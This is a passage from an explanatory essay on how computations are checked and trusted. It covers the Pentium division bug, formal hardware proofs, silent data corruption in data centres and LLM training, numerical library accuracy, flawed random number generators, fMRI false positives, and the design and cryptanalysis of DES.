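IBM assumed an error rate 90 times Intel's, but it assumed 4,200 times as many divisions. Gwennap objected to IBM's division count because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. The Pentium always gives the same answer to the same division, so repeating a correct one adds no new chance of error. Gwennap also considered IBM's error rate an extreme upper limit and noted that IBM sold a competing processor.

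Gwennap's objection to IBM's 24 days is convincing, but Intel's assumption that digits are random was also poor. Pratt calculated that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would make an error every 75 minutes. When he instead started with the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results, a division error occurred every few minutes.

A spreadsheet user doing 1,000 different divisions a day would probably wait at least a few centuries for an error. But Gwennap estimated that some engineers' programs did 100 million divisions a day, which at Intel's own rate means an error about every three months.

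### What customers wanted

Most customers wanted a replacement. They were angry that Intel required them to persuade it that they needed a chip that divided correctly, and online complaints grew after Intel set this requirement. The dispute largely ended once Intel dropped the requirement, although the published explanation of the fault was still incomplete and probably wrong.

Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that people were so upset because they could easily reproduce the error. Anyone with a spreadsheet could divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiply the answer by 3,145,727 and see that the result was 256 too small. Customers could conclude that the chip was faulty without knowing anything about its division lookup table.

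*The Pentium Problem* records the complaint that users could not tell whether an earlier calculation had been wrong without repeating all of it on another computer. But the division error seems to have rarely caused harm. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, from the makers of the mathematical program Mathematica, reports that their large set of routine tests had never triggered the error by chance, and that no user had reported encountering it. Shirriff found no convincing case of anyone except Nicely noticing it during real work. For the most part, Nicely agreed with Intel that the average user had little to fear.

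A small group of engineers and mathematicians wanted to understand the divider itself. According to *Undocumented Corner*, Andreas Kaiser computed about 25 billion reciprocals on a Pentium and posted the ones it got wrong. Coe saw a pattern in them, deduced how the chip divided, and wrote a model that predicted most of the errors. The model also led Coe to the division worked through above, whose error was thousands of times larger than the one Nicely had found.

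Coe wrote that Intel appeared to be minimizing the problem by focusing on the one-in-nine-billion rate and the small error in Nicely's example. He published the analysis so that users could be "a peer to Intel" in deciding which applications were at risk. This was a demand to inspect the design, which outsiders largely met themselves by reconstructing the design from the chip's errors.

Their understanding had a practical use. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a way for software to recognize divisors that could trigger the error and multiply both numbers by the same constant before dividing, which leaves the true answer unchanged. Software companies could use this method to protect customers who still had the old chip. Gwennap estimated the loss of speed at less than 5%.

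Intel's *1994 Annual Report* drew the lesson that the PC had become a standard consumer product, whose buyers had more demanding and more varied expectations than earlier computer users. In 1995, Intel also began publishing a list of the Pentium's known errors. Customers had lacked this information in the summer of 1994, when Intel knew about the division error but they did not.

### Entries that nobody thought to test

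Pratt pointed out a weakness in testing every entry in a circuit's table. If the designers believe that no division can reach an entry, they will not look for a test that reaches it. The Pentium's missing entries were in the part of the table its designers had marked as unused, so the belief that caused the error also kept them from deliberately testing for it. Random tests do not depend on that belief, but each random division had only a one in nine billion chance of exposing the error.

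A tester can still do better than choosing numbers at random. Edelman describes a program by William Kahan, a leading figure in the work on IEEE 754, that concentrates on numbers near the boundaries in the table, where mistakes are most likely. Edelman also mentions a method by Randal Bryant that checks directly whether the table keeps every remainder within its limits, so it doesn't depend on a division happening to reach the bad entry.

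Pratt also argued that a proof checked only by hand could be worse than none, because engineers who trust it may see little reason to have a computer check it. This is too strong as a general rule, since working through a proof by hand often exposes mistakes, but it is a fair warning about using such a proof to justify less testing.

### What AMD and Intel proved

Intel's competitor AMD had a computer-checked proof for the division method of its K5 processor by March 1996. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996) describe it in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Algorithm*. Instead of using SRT, the K5 looks up a rough value of 1/*d* in a 128-entry table, improves it twice, and uses the result to calculate four large pieces of the answer, which it adds together.

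Moore and colleagues proved that the method returns the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for every pair of ordinary numbers in the chip's formats with a nonzero divisor. The proof required the table's values to be accurate enough, and the proof program checked all 128 of them in about a thirtieth of a second. Because it checked every entry, including any that someone might have thought unreachable, it would have caught a wrong entry that affected the answer.

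The K5 proof covered the method, on the assumption that the hardware for adding, multiplying and rounding worked correctly. For AMD's later K7, Russinoff proved that a detailed description of the multiplication, division and square root circuits was correct. Before the design was final, the first attempts at the proof exposed two flaws that some 80 million tests had not revealed.

A computer checked each of the roughly 3,000 intermediate results in Russinoff's finished proof. Russinoff still wrote out the argument in ordinary mathematics, believing that readers should not have to accept a result just because an obscure program had approved it, and that people can fully understand and reuse a theory only if its proof is readable.

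Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, write that formal verification of arithmetic has been a priority at the company since the Pentium error. Their main technique is symbolic simulation, which feeds a circuit variables such as *a* and *b* where an ordinary simulation would use particular 0s and 1s. It works out an expression for each output, such as "*a* AND *b*", so a single run covers every combination of inputs.

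Even after the first proofs, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported in May of that year another arithmetic flaw in Intel's products, in how the Pentium Pro and Pentium II converted some floating-point numbers to integers. But Intel gradually extended the method, and for the Core i7, launched in 2008, it replaced most testing of one major part of the processor with proof. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report the results in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*.

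The chip's execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 different basic operations. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or more than 10⁴⁸. Simulating the chip before manufacture is also extremely slow. All the simulation Intel ran on its large collection of servers amounted to no more than a few minutes of running a real processor.

The project took about 20 person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been. Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor, and Intel had to fix them before production. In one case the formal specification was incomplete, and in another the engineers had not yet finished the relevant proof. In the third, the cluster correctly followed an agreed procedure for communicating with the memory system, but the procedure was wrong. Tests of the whole chip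 caught two further bugs that the proofs had missed.

Kaivola and colleagues attributed three of the five misses to wrong specifications, two to unfinished work, and none to a faulty method of proof. Division has the advantage of a short specification that people had agreed on years earlier, whereas Intel's engineers had to write their own specifications for many of the processor's internal operations.

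Bar Kama and Kaivola later used symbolic simulation even without a full specification. They examined about 2,000 operations, and Intel had left the results of roughly a tenth of them at least partly undefined. Since each symbol in an output has a name, they could see which data had influenced that output. In six to eight weeks they found several previously unknown ways data might leak from one operation into another.

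### Chips that fail individually

Every flawed Pentium gave the same wrong answers because they all had the same design error. Even when engineers have proved a design correct, a tiny manufacturing defect can make one processor compute incorrectly while thousands of others of the same model work correctly. A chip that passed its factory tests can also deteriorate with age. When a chip produces wrong results without any error being reported, engineers call it silent data corruption.

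Google and Facebook (now Meta) drew attention to the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty cores (processing units on a chip) for every several thousand machines. One faulty core made encryption errors that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, so a test that encrypted and then decrypted a message on that core would have passed. Decrypting the message on any other core produced gibberish.

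Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a similar case in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. Files were disappearing from a database because a program had calculated their size as zero and so ignored them. The engineers traced the fault to one core of one machine. When the core raised 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the fraction, it returned 0 instead of 156, although it got many similar calculations right.

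Data centre operators have to find each defective core separately and keep testing the healthy ones as they age, whereas programmers can fix a software bug once and send the correction to everyone. Engineers at both companies responded with more tests, which they ran repeatedly on machines in service. They did not need a new explanation of how the processor was supposed to work, because its design was usually sound. After the Pentium error, Nicely had recommended the more demanding precaution of doing each critical calculation twice, preferably on different processors with different software.

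Training an AI model can use thousands of chips for weeks, so even a rare defect is likely to turn up somewhere. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn as faulty. Most individual errors were small, but the models still ended up with different internal values, and in some cases the errors visibly disrupted training. Small errors are hard to spot because nobody knows in advance what those values should be.

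Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a way to detect hardware errors without knowing the right answer. When a training step produced suspicious measurements, the system immediately repeated it and compared checksums from each chip. Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and about 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps. The engineers could usually identify a faulty chip and remove it within minutes, whereas on earlier large training runs the search could take many hours.

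## Numerical libraries and random number generators

A processor that meets IEEE 754 rounds the result of each operation correctly, but a program may perform billions of operations, and the rounding errors can combine into a badly wrong answer. Most scientists leave this problem to the people who write numerical libraries.

### Lost digits

The variance of a set of numbers measures how widely they spread around their average. Textbooks give two formulas for it. The first subtracts the average from each number, squares the differences and adds them up. The second adds up the squares of the numbers, then squares the sum of the numbers, divides that by the count and subtracts the result from the sum of squares. Both then divide by one less than the count. The two formulas are algebraically identical, and programmers liked the second because it needs only one pass through the data.

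For 1001, 1002 and 1003, the differences from the average are −1, 0 and 1, so the variance is 2/2, or 1. The second formula subtracts 3,012,012 from 3,012,014, divides by 2, and also gets 1. But a machine that keeps only six digits stores both large numbers as 3,012,010, so it gets a variance of 0.

The formula is mathematically correct, and the machine rounded every operation correctly. The final subtraction cancelled the digits that the two numbers shared, but earlier rounding had already removed the digits that should have remained. The subtraction itself added no error. The routine would have passed a test on the values 1, 2 and 3.

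### Error bounds and published libraries

Numerical analysts can predict this failure without running the program. When a machine adds *a* and *b*, it returns (*a* + *b*)(1 + δ), where δ is no larger than a known limit *u*. With six decimal digits, *u* is 0.000005. Adding a third number *c* gives

((*a* + *b*)(1 + δ₁) + *c*)(1 + δ₂)

Multiplying this out gives the exact sum of three slightly different numbers, each changed by a fraction of at most about 2*u*. For *n* numbers the limit is about (*n* − 1)*u*, so the error in the total is at most about (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values. In the variance example, adding up the squares could introduce an error of about 30, while the difference the formula needs is only 2. The bound shows that the answer is unreliable, though not that it is necessarily wrong.

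James Wilkinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory made this style of argument, called backward error analysis, standard in the 1950s and 1960s. It separates the error that a method introduces from the sensitivity of the problem, which analysts measure with a condition number. Even with an excellent method, a result can lose roughly three digits of accuracy when the condition number is 1,000 and six when it is a million. A backward error bound is proved for every permitted input, but it applies only to the method, and a programmer can still make a mistake in the code.

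Wilkinson and Christian Reinsch published a collection of carefully analysed matrix routines in 1971. Argonne National Laboratory translated many of them into Fortran as EISPACK, and other laboratories and universities tested it on their own makes of computer. LINPACK, a library for solving linear equations and fitting data, followed in 1979. Some of its routines estimate the condition number, so a user can see when the answer may have lost digits of accuracy.

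Users of these libraries could therefore consult published error analysis, source code and tests from several kinds of machine, though most probably just called the routines. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* argues that reviewing a general mathematical library takes a lot of work but is worthwhile because so many people use the library. Specialist scientific packages are harder to review because they are too big for one person to assess in a sitting and have too few users to justify an expensive audit.

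### Longley's regression test

James Longley, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, tested the accuracy of regression programs. Regression finds the combination of several variables that best predicts another. Longley used six variables, including national output, population and the year, to predict American employment from 1947 to 1962. He worked out the answer on a desk calculator and compared it with the programs' results.

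Longley (1967) reported that most of the programs became accurate only after someone altered the data or the program. He concluded that people needed to understand the basic arithmetic operations and their effect on accuracy.

Output, population and the year all rose together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even with the variables scaled to similar sizes, the problem has a condition number of about 43,000, so a calculation can lose between four and five digits of accuracy. The usual method of the time first multiplied the table of data by itself. This squares the condition number to almost 2 billion and can lose nine digits, more than the eight that a machine might store. Gene Golub had published a method in 1965 that works on the original table and avoids the squaring.

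Longley's dataset became a standard test. In 1985 Leland Wilkinson, who wrote the statistics program SYSTAT, added a set of deliberately awkward problems. One used the whole numbers from 99,999,991 to 99,999,999. For these, the second variance formula subtracts two numbers near 9 × 10¹⁶ that differ by only 60, but neighbouring 64-bit values of that size are 16 apart. In the late 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a larger collection of reference datasets, including Longley's, with answers it had calculated to hundreds of digits. Testers could then check programs against reliable answers to problems that earlier programs had got wrong.

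### Why spreadsheet users stayed

Bruce McCullough and Berry Wilson ran the reference datasets through Microsoft's Excel 97 and in 1999 judged it inadequate for statistical work. Its standard deviation function used the second variance formula. In 2002 they reported that Microsoft had not fixed the main problems in the next two versions and had made one of the random number functions worse. Excel 2003 switched to the better variance formula, but its new random number generator sometimes returned negative numbers instead of values between 0 and 1.

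People kept using Excel even though anyone could reproduce the variance error by typing in three numbers. Pentium owners could also reproduce the division error, so ease of demonstration can't explain the difference between the two cases. One likely reason is that the numbers that triggered Excel's error looked contrived, while typical sales figures gave the right answer. Statisticians who cared about the last few digits already had other software. Excel users also had no faulty hardware to return, and switching programs would have meant giving up shared files and years of habit.

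Excel turned the names of genes such as SEPT2 into dates. In 2016 Mark Ziemann and colleagues found such errors in about a fifth of the papers with Excel gene lists that they checked. In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed the affected genes so that geneticists could keep using spreadsheets. Microsoft added a way to switch off the conversion in 2023.

### RANDU

A random number generator can output any value in its range, so no single output can be wrong. Testers have to look for patterns across many outputs, and they can only test for patterns they have thought of.

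RANDU, which IBM distributed to scientists in the 1960s, multiplied the previous value by 65,539 and kept the remainder after dividing by 2³¹. Dividing that value by 2³¹ gave a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 2¹⁶ + 3, which made the calculation fast. But two steps of the generator multiply a value by

(2¹⁶ + 3)² = 2³² + 6 × 2¹⁶ + 9

The first term vanishes because 2³² is a multiple of 2³¹. The rest equals 6 × (2¹⁶ + 3) − 9, so each value is six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, again keeping only the remainder. Starting from 1, the second value is 65,539 and the third is 6 × 65,539 − 9 × 1 = 393,225.

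For three consecutive outputs *x*, *y* and *z* between 0 and 1, this means that 9*x* − 6*y* + *z* is always a whole number. This number must be more than −6 and less than 10, which leaves fifteen possibilities. If a program uses the three outputs as the coordinates of a point in a cube, every point therefore lies on one of fifteen parallel planes. For example, when *x* is below 0.01 and *y* is between 0.10 and 0.11, *z* always falls between 0.51 and 0.66.

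George Marsaglia showed in 1968 that every generator of this general type has such planes. A generator with RANDU's modulus could have had as many as 2,344. A test that only checked whether single values were evenly spread would have missed the problem, but anyone who read the one-line formula and did the algebra could have found it. The textbook *Numerical Recipes* recounts that one of its authors plotted some supposedly random points, saw only eleven planes, and complained to the computer centre. A consultant replied that the centre guaranteed that each number was random individually, but not that more than one of them was.

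### Good generators and wrong physics

Newer generators passed much harder tests, and physicists used them in Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. They often simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The two-dimensional version has an exact solution, so physicists could check their results against a known answer, which most simulations don't have.

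According to Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*, Alan Ferrenberg of the University of Georgia was preparing to simulate a three-dimensional model when he tried his program on the two-dimensional version and got the wrong answer. When he switched to an older generator with well-known defects, the answer was much closer to correct. In *Monte Carlo simulations*, Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992) blamed subtle correlations in generators that people considered high quality. They concluded that researchers must test each algorithm together with the generator it will use, whatever tests the generator has already passed.

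Coddington (1993) repeated and extended the work in *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation*. R250, a fast generator popular with physicists, gave an average energy 32 standard errors from the exact value and a specific heat 70 standard errors off. These errors appeared with the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of magnets at once. With an older algorithm that handles one magnet at a time, R250's results in runs of the same length were within a third of a standard error of the exact values. A physicist who had gotten good results from R250 for years could have started getting wrong ones after changing only the simulation method.

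Coddington disputed that the failed generators deserved to be called good. Critics had already found weaknesses in some of them, and nobody had published test results for two others. This is fair, but R250 had done well in earlier statistical tests. Europhysics News (1993) observed that nobody had proved any generator random enough for every calculation, and that confidence had rested mainly on a lack of counterexamples.

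Physicists then wanted to know why the generators failed. Ferrenberg's group suggested that correlations between individual bits were the cause, but Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues (1993) looked for these in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers* and found none. Mertens and Bauke (2004) gave a full explanation in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*, twelve years after the original discovery.

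The Wolff algorithm grows a cluster by using a random number to accept or reject each neighbouring magnet, and it stops when no candidates are left. The last few numbers before it stops are therefore mostly ones that led to rejection, even when the random numbers are perfect. R250 makes each new number by comparing the binary digits of two earlier ones and writing a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose a leading 1 means "reject" and both earlier numbers come from the end of a cluster, where 60% of leading digits are 1s. The new leading digit is then 1 with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, instead of 50%, so the program accepts slightly too often and the next cluster grows too large.

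Knowing the mechanism suggested a repair that needed little extra computation. Mertens and Bauke modified a related generator, which adds two earlier numbers, by multiplying each result by a small odd number. Multiplying by 3 made the errors much smaller, and multiplying by 5 practically removed them.

Most users needed advice sooner than that. Coddington recommended running every simulation with at least two very different generators and comparing the results, which is again differential testing. *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Simulation of Statistical physics Problem* describes how R250 gained and then lost favor. It then passes on the advice to use well-known generators that others have tested and many practitioners use, although in 1991 that advice would have led users to R250.

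### Nine views of the same rock

Oil companies look for deposits by sending sound waves into the ground and processing the echoes. Competing firms had secretly written their own software for this, often from the same published mathematics, so Les Hatton and Andy Roberts could treat the programs as an experiment in N-version programming. They compared nine commercial packages, each about 750,000 lines long (Hatton 1997, *The T-Experiments*). All nine processed the same recordings using 14 published algorithms. A 46-page document specified the order of the steps and every setting a user could choose.

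After reading the data from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, or about six significant figures. By the last step, when a geologist would start interpreting the picture, they agreed to only one significant figure. Geologists relied on two or three figures for some conclusions, and experienced ones confirmed that the nine pictures could support different views of where the oil was. Hatton warned that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

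Comparing packages measures how much they disagree, but without a known right answer it can't show which is most accurate. Rounding differences can also grow during heavy processing of noisy data, even if nobody has made a mistake. Hatton had good evidence that rounding was not the main cause of the disagreement. In an earlier study, one package had given results that agreed to four figures when run on different computers with different compilers. When he and Roberts reported particular discrepancies to developers, the developers found a fault every time, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. Some packages had also shifted the data by one or two time steps, a classic counting error, and the researchers had to undo these shifts before comparing anything else.

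Although the companies had quality systems and written test policies, Hatton and Roberts found that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. Vague specifications increased the disagreement, which was two to seven times worse for algorithms that the firms had not taken from a shared published definition. Hatton wanted scientists to treat a computed result like an unconfirmed experiment and have someone reproduce it with independently written software. Citing Knight and Leveson, he accepted that agreement between programs would not guarantee a right answer.

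AI models can be more sensitive to a change of computer than Hatton's seismic package was. In 2025 Jiayi Yuan and colleagues gave reasoning models the same questions while varying the type and number of chips and the number of questions processed together. The models always output the most probable next token, so their answers should have been identical. But these changes alter the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. A slightly different sum can change one token, and every later token depends on it. With 16-bit arithmetic, one model's accuracy varied by up to 9%. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

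### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Functional MRI tracks blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels, to see which areas respond to a task. With so many voxels, some will seem active by chance. Researchers often deal with this by marking every voxel that passes an initial threshold, then keeping only the clumps of marked voxels that are bigger than chance would likely produce. The software calculates the size cutoff. At the usual setting, no more than 5% of studies with no real effect should produce a false positive.

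Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked this with real scans. They took scans of healthy people at rest, analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, and compared randomly drawn groups. Any significant difference between two groups was a false alarm. In the first version, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), they ran nearly two million analyses on scans from 396 people and found false alarm rates of up to 60% with the leading packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. In the final version, they ran three million analyses and reported rates of up to 70%.

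False-positive rates were far higher with a lenient initial threshold of 0.01 than with 0.001. The packages' formulas assumed that the similarity between neighbouring voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and does so equally everywhere in the brain. In real scans the similarity extends further and varies from place to place, so large clumps turn up by chance more often than the formulas predict. A method that shuffles the group labels many times and counts the resulting clumps does not need these assumptions. It gave about the right rate when comparing two groups, but not always when testing a single group.

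The researchers also found a 15-year-old programming error in AFNI's tool for setting the clump size, which made its results too lenient. The Stanford Center for Reproducible Neuroscience reported that a growing number of papers had done most of their analysis in another package and then switched to AFNI for just this step, apparently choosing that black box because it gave "better" results.

AFNI's maintainers objected to the coverage of their bug. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, repeated the simulations with and without the bug and found that it typically raised the false alarm rate by 3 to 5 percentage points at the lenient threshold and by 1 or 2 at the strict one. They added that most rates in the original study were between 20% and 40% at the lenient threshold, and that highlighting the 70% maximum was "unnecessarily alarmist". They were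 right that typical figures are more informative than the worst one, but 20% to 40% is still four to eight times the nominal 5%.

*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) defended the theory behind SPM. Its formulas are approximations that hold only for high thresholds, and specialists had known this for years. Flandin and Friston also criticized the study for giving every subject the same pretend task, because a real fluctuation shared by all the scans could then look like a response. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) answered this criticism by randomizing the task timing for each subject, and the false alarm rates did not fall.

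The first defence is correct about the mathematics, but it doesn't help users much, because the packages accepted low thresholds and FSL used 0.01 by default. Reading the source code would not have revealed the problem, because most of the excess came from code that did what its designers intended. Finding the problem took many real scans, which became available only when laboratories began to share their data.

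The paper's summary originally implied that the problem cast doubt on some 40,000 studies. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, wrote in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that he regretted the number. He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the lenient threshold and that another 13,000 or so had not corrected for the number of voxels. The authors published a correction, and Nichols called for researchers to share their data and complete statistical maps so that others could redo doubtful analyses.

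Many researchers kept using whatever their software offered. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 53% of studies using the clump method chose a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one, compared with 61% in an earlier survey. Among FSL users, the share choosing 0.001 or stricter rose only from about 20% to 23%.

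## Cryptographic algorithms

DES, the American government's standard cipher from 1977, encrypts messages with a secret 56-bit key. It cuts the message into 64-bit blocks, splits each block in half and mixes the halves in sixteen rounds. In each round it feeds one half and part of the key into a function *f*, then combines the result with the other half by XOR, an operation that writes a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. The receiver can decrypt by running the rounds in reverse because XORing the same bits a second time cancels the first.

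Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, pointed out in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that decryption works whatever the function *f* is, but that the choice of *f* affects how secure the cipher is. If *f* always returned zero, the cipher would only rearrange the bits of the message, in an order anyone could look up, but it would still decrypt every message perfectly and pass the same functional tests as a strong cipher.

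Standards bodies publish sample keys and messages with the correct results, which programmers can use to find errors in their implementation of a cipher. These samples can't show that the cipher itself is secure, and statistical tests are little better for that purpose. For example, someone could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with an excellent cipher, using a key printed in the user manual. The output would pass any randomness test that did not use that key, but anyone with the manual could predict all of it.

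Ciphers are hard to test because of their specification. A divider's specification gives the right output for each pair of numbers, but a cipher's has to require that no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can learn about the messages without the key. That covers every method of attack, including those nobody has invented yet, so a tester can't list them all.

### Failed attacks and conditional proofs

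Cryptographers publish a design and invite other people to break it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that confidence must rest on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not on the absence of attacks. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. RSA, a widely used method from 1978, is the usual example of a system with a long record. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher at Columbia University, notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that RSA's security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years.

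Trusting a cipher because it has survived attacks resembles a proven-in-use argument, but nobody can quantify the evidence. Attacks are not random draws from a fixed population, so the 3/*p* rule does not apply. The strength of the evidence depends on who attacked the cipher, how hard they tried, and what ideas they used. The record may also omit successful attacks, and engineers cannot correct it, because an intelligence agency that breaks a cipher has good reason to keep that secret.

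Researchers can at least measure a cipher's security margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. If the best attack after twenty years breaks seven rounds out of ten, the remaining three give users some protection against better attacks.

Cryptographers also write proofs, usually conditional ones called reductions, which show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that people believe is hard. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption method is one of the simplest examples. The owner publishes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and a sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by *N*.

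Suppose *N* = 77 and somebody has a method for undoing Rabin's encryption. They pick a number such as 10, square it to get 100, and divide by 77, which leaves a remainder of 23. The only other numbers below 77 whose squares leave 23 are 32, 45 and 67. The method receives only the 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four was picked. If it returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. An answer of 32 would also reveal a factor, but 10 or 67 would not, so each attempt has an even chance of success. Anyone who can decrypt Rabin's messages can therefore factor *N*. Factoring 77 is easy anyway, but nobody knows how to factor a number of several hundred digits on an ordinary computer.

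The proof does not show that factoring is hard, and it assumes that the attacker only listens. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt 23 and reveal the answer can use the same argument to find the secret primes, so the proof also describes an attack. Later definitions of security allow for attackers who can obtain decryptions. For RSA, nobody has even proved that breaking it requires factoring, which is why Bellovin writes "probably".

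### The tables in DES

The function *f* in DES uses eight tables, called S-boxes, that each take six bits and return four. The government published every entry, but IBM did not explain how its team had chosen them, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes, had advised IBM on the design. Many people suspected a backdoor, and they wanted the design rationale because examining the complete cipher had not settled the question.

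In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to publish a method that showed what the tables were for. It is called differential cryptanalysis, and the first row of the first DES table is enough to show how it works:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 14 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

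A tiny cipher might have two secret numbers from 0 to 15, *k*₁ and *k*₂, which make 256 possible keys. It XORs the message with *k*₁, looks up the result in the row above, and XORs the output with *k*₂. An attacker gets the owner to encrypt 7 and 12. In binary these are 0111 and 1100, and their XOR difference is 1011, or 11. XORing both messages with the same *k*₁ flips the same bits in each, so the attacker knows that the two table inputs still differ by 11, without knowing either input.

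The ciphertexts come back as 4 and 3, which differ by 7. The second secret number also flipped the same bits in both, so the table's outputs must differ by 7 as well. Eight pairs of inputs differ by 11, and the attacker can work out in advance what each would produce:

| Inputs | 0, 11 | 1, 10 | 2, 9 | 3, 8 | 4, 15 | 5, 14 | 6, 13 | 7, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between outputs | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 13 |

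Only inputs 2 and 9 give a difference of 7. The message 7 therefore became either 2 or 9, so *k*₁ is 5 or 14. The ciphertext then gives *k*₂ as 9 in the first case and 14 in the second. A third message identifies the correct pair without a search through all 256 keys, because 0 encrypts to 6 under the first pair and 14 under the second.

With sixteen rounds, the attacker sees differences only at the beginning and the end, and has to guess the ones in between. In the row above, a difference of 11 turns into 2 half the time, so 2 is the best guess. The attacker guesses a whole chain of such differences, encrypts many pairs of messages, and looks for pairs whose ciphertexts differ as the chain predicts. Those pairs reveal bits of the key. The probabilities multiply along the chain, so a designer can resist the attack by making even the best guess at each step unlikely to be right, and by requiring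 many guesses.

According to Coppersmith, IBM required that, for any difference between two inputs to a six-bit DES table, no single output difference should occur in more than eight of the 32 possible pairs, or a quarter of them. The first table reaches this limit, since an input difference of 110100 gives an output difference of 0010 in exactly eight pairs. Another rule required outputs to differ in at least two bits whenever inputs differed in one, so that a small change would spread to more tables in the next round. The designers aimed to involve an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over the twelve rounds that an attacker has to predict. If the tables behave independently, which is a simplification, a chain of predicted differences has at most a (1/4)¹⁹ chance of holding, or about one in 275 billion.

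The attack in Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) needs 2⁴⁷ messages, about 140 trillion, to break the full cipher. The attacker has to choose these messages, which total more than a million gigabytes, and get someone who holds the key to encrypt them. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer. Almost any other structural change also made the cipher much weaker.

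### What the secrecy concealed

Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that IBM's team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to defeat it. He published the design rules the following year. The team had kept silent after talks with the NSA because publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

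Coppersmith had helped design the DES tables, so he was not a neutral source. But anyone could check the published entries against his rules, and Biham and Shamir had already found that altered versions of DES were weaker. The suspicion that the unexplained tables hid a weakness to differential cryptanalysis was mistaken but reasonable, since an outsider in 1977 had no way to tell whether the tables made the cipher stronger or weaker.

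Secrecy also hurt designers elsewhere, who could not learn from what was withheld. FEAL's Japanese designers described their cipher as better than DES in several respects. Its first version had four rounds, and researchers eventually broke it with five known messages.

One of IBM's rules required that no single output bit of a table be close to a simple XOR of input bits, but the rules did not rule out such patterns in combinations of output bits. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published an attack that used these combinations. In the fifth table, the XOR of all four output bits equals one particular input bit for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where 32 would be ideal. The next year Matsui used such imbalances to recover a DES key in 50 days with twelve workstations, although the attack needed about 9 trillion messages with their ciphertexts. Biham and Shamir had asked Coppersmith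 whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team knew, and he refused to answer, so although the disclosure explained the tables, it remained unclear what else the NSA knew.

The real weakness of DES was its published key length of 56 bits, which allows about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try them all in about a day. Other researchers proposed longer keys, but the National Bureau of Standards, which was responsible for the standard, did not adopt them. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Diffie and Hellman had been able to foresee this from the number of possible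 keys, without understanding the cipher's substitution tables.

### An open competition for AES

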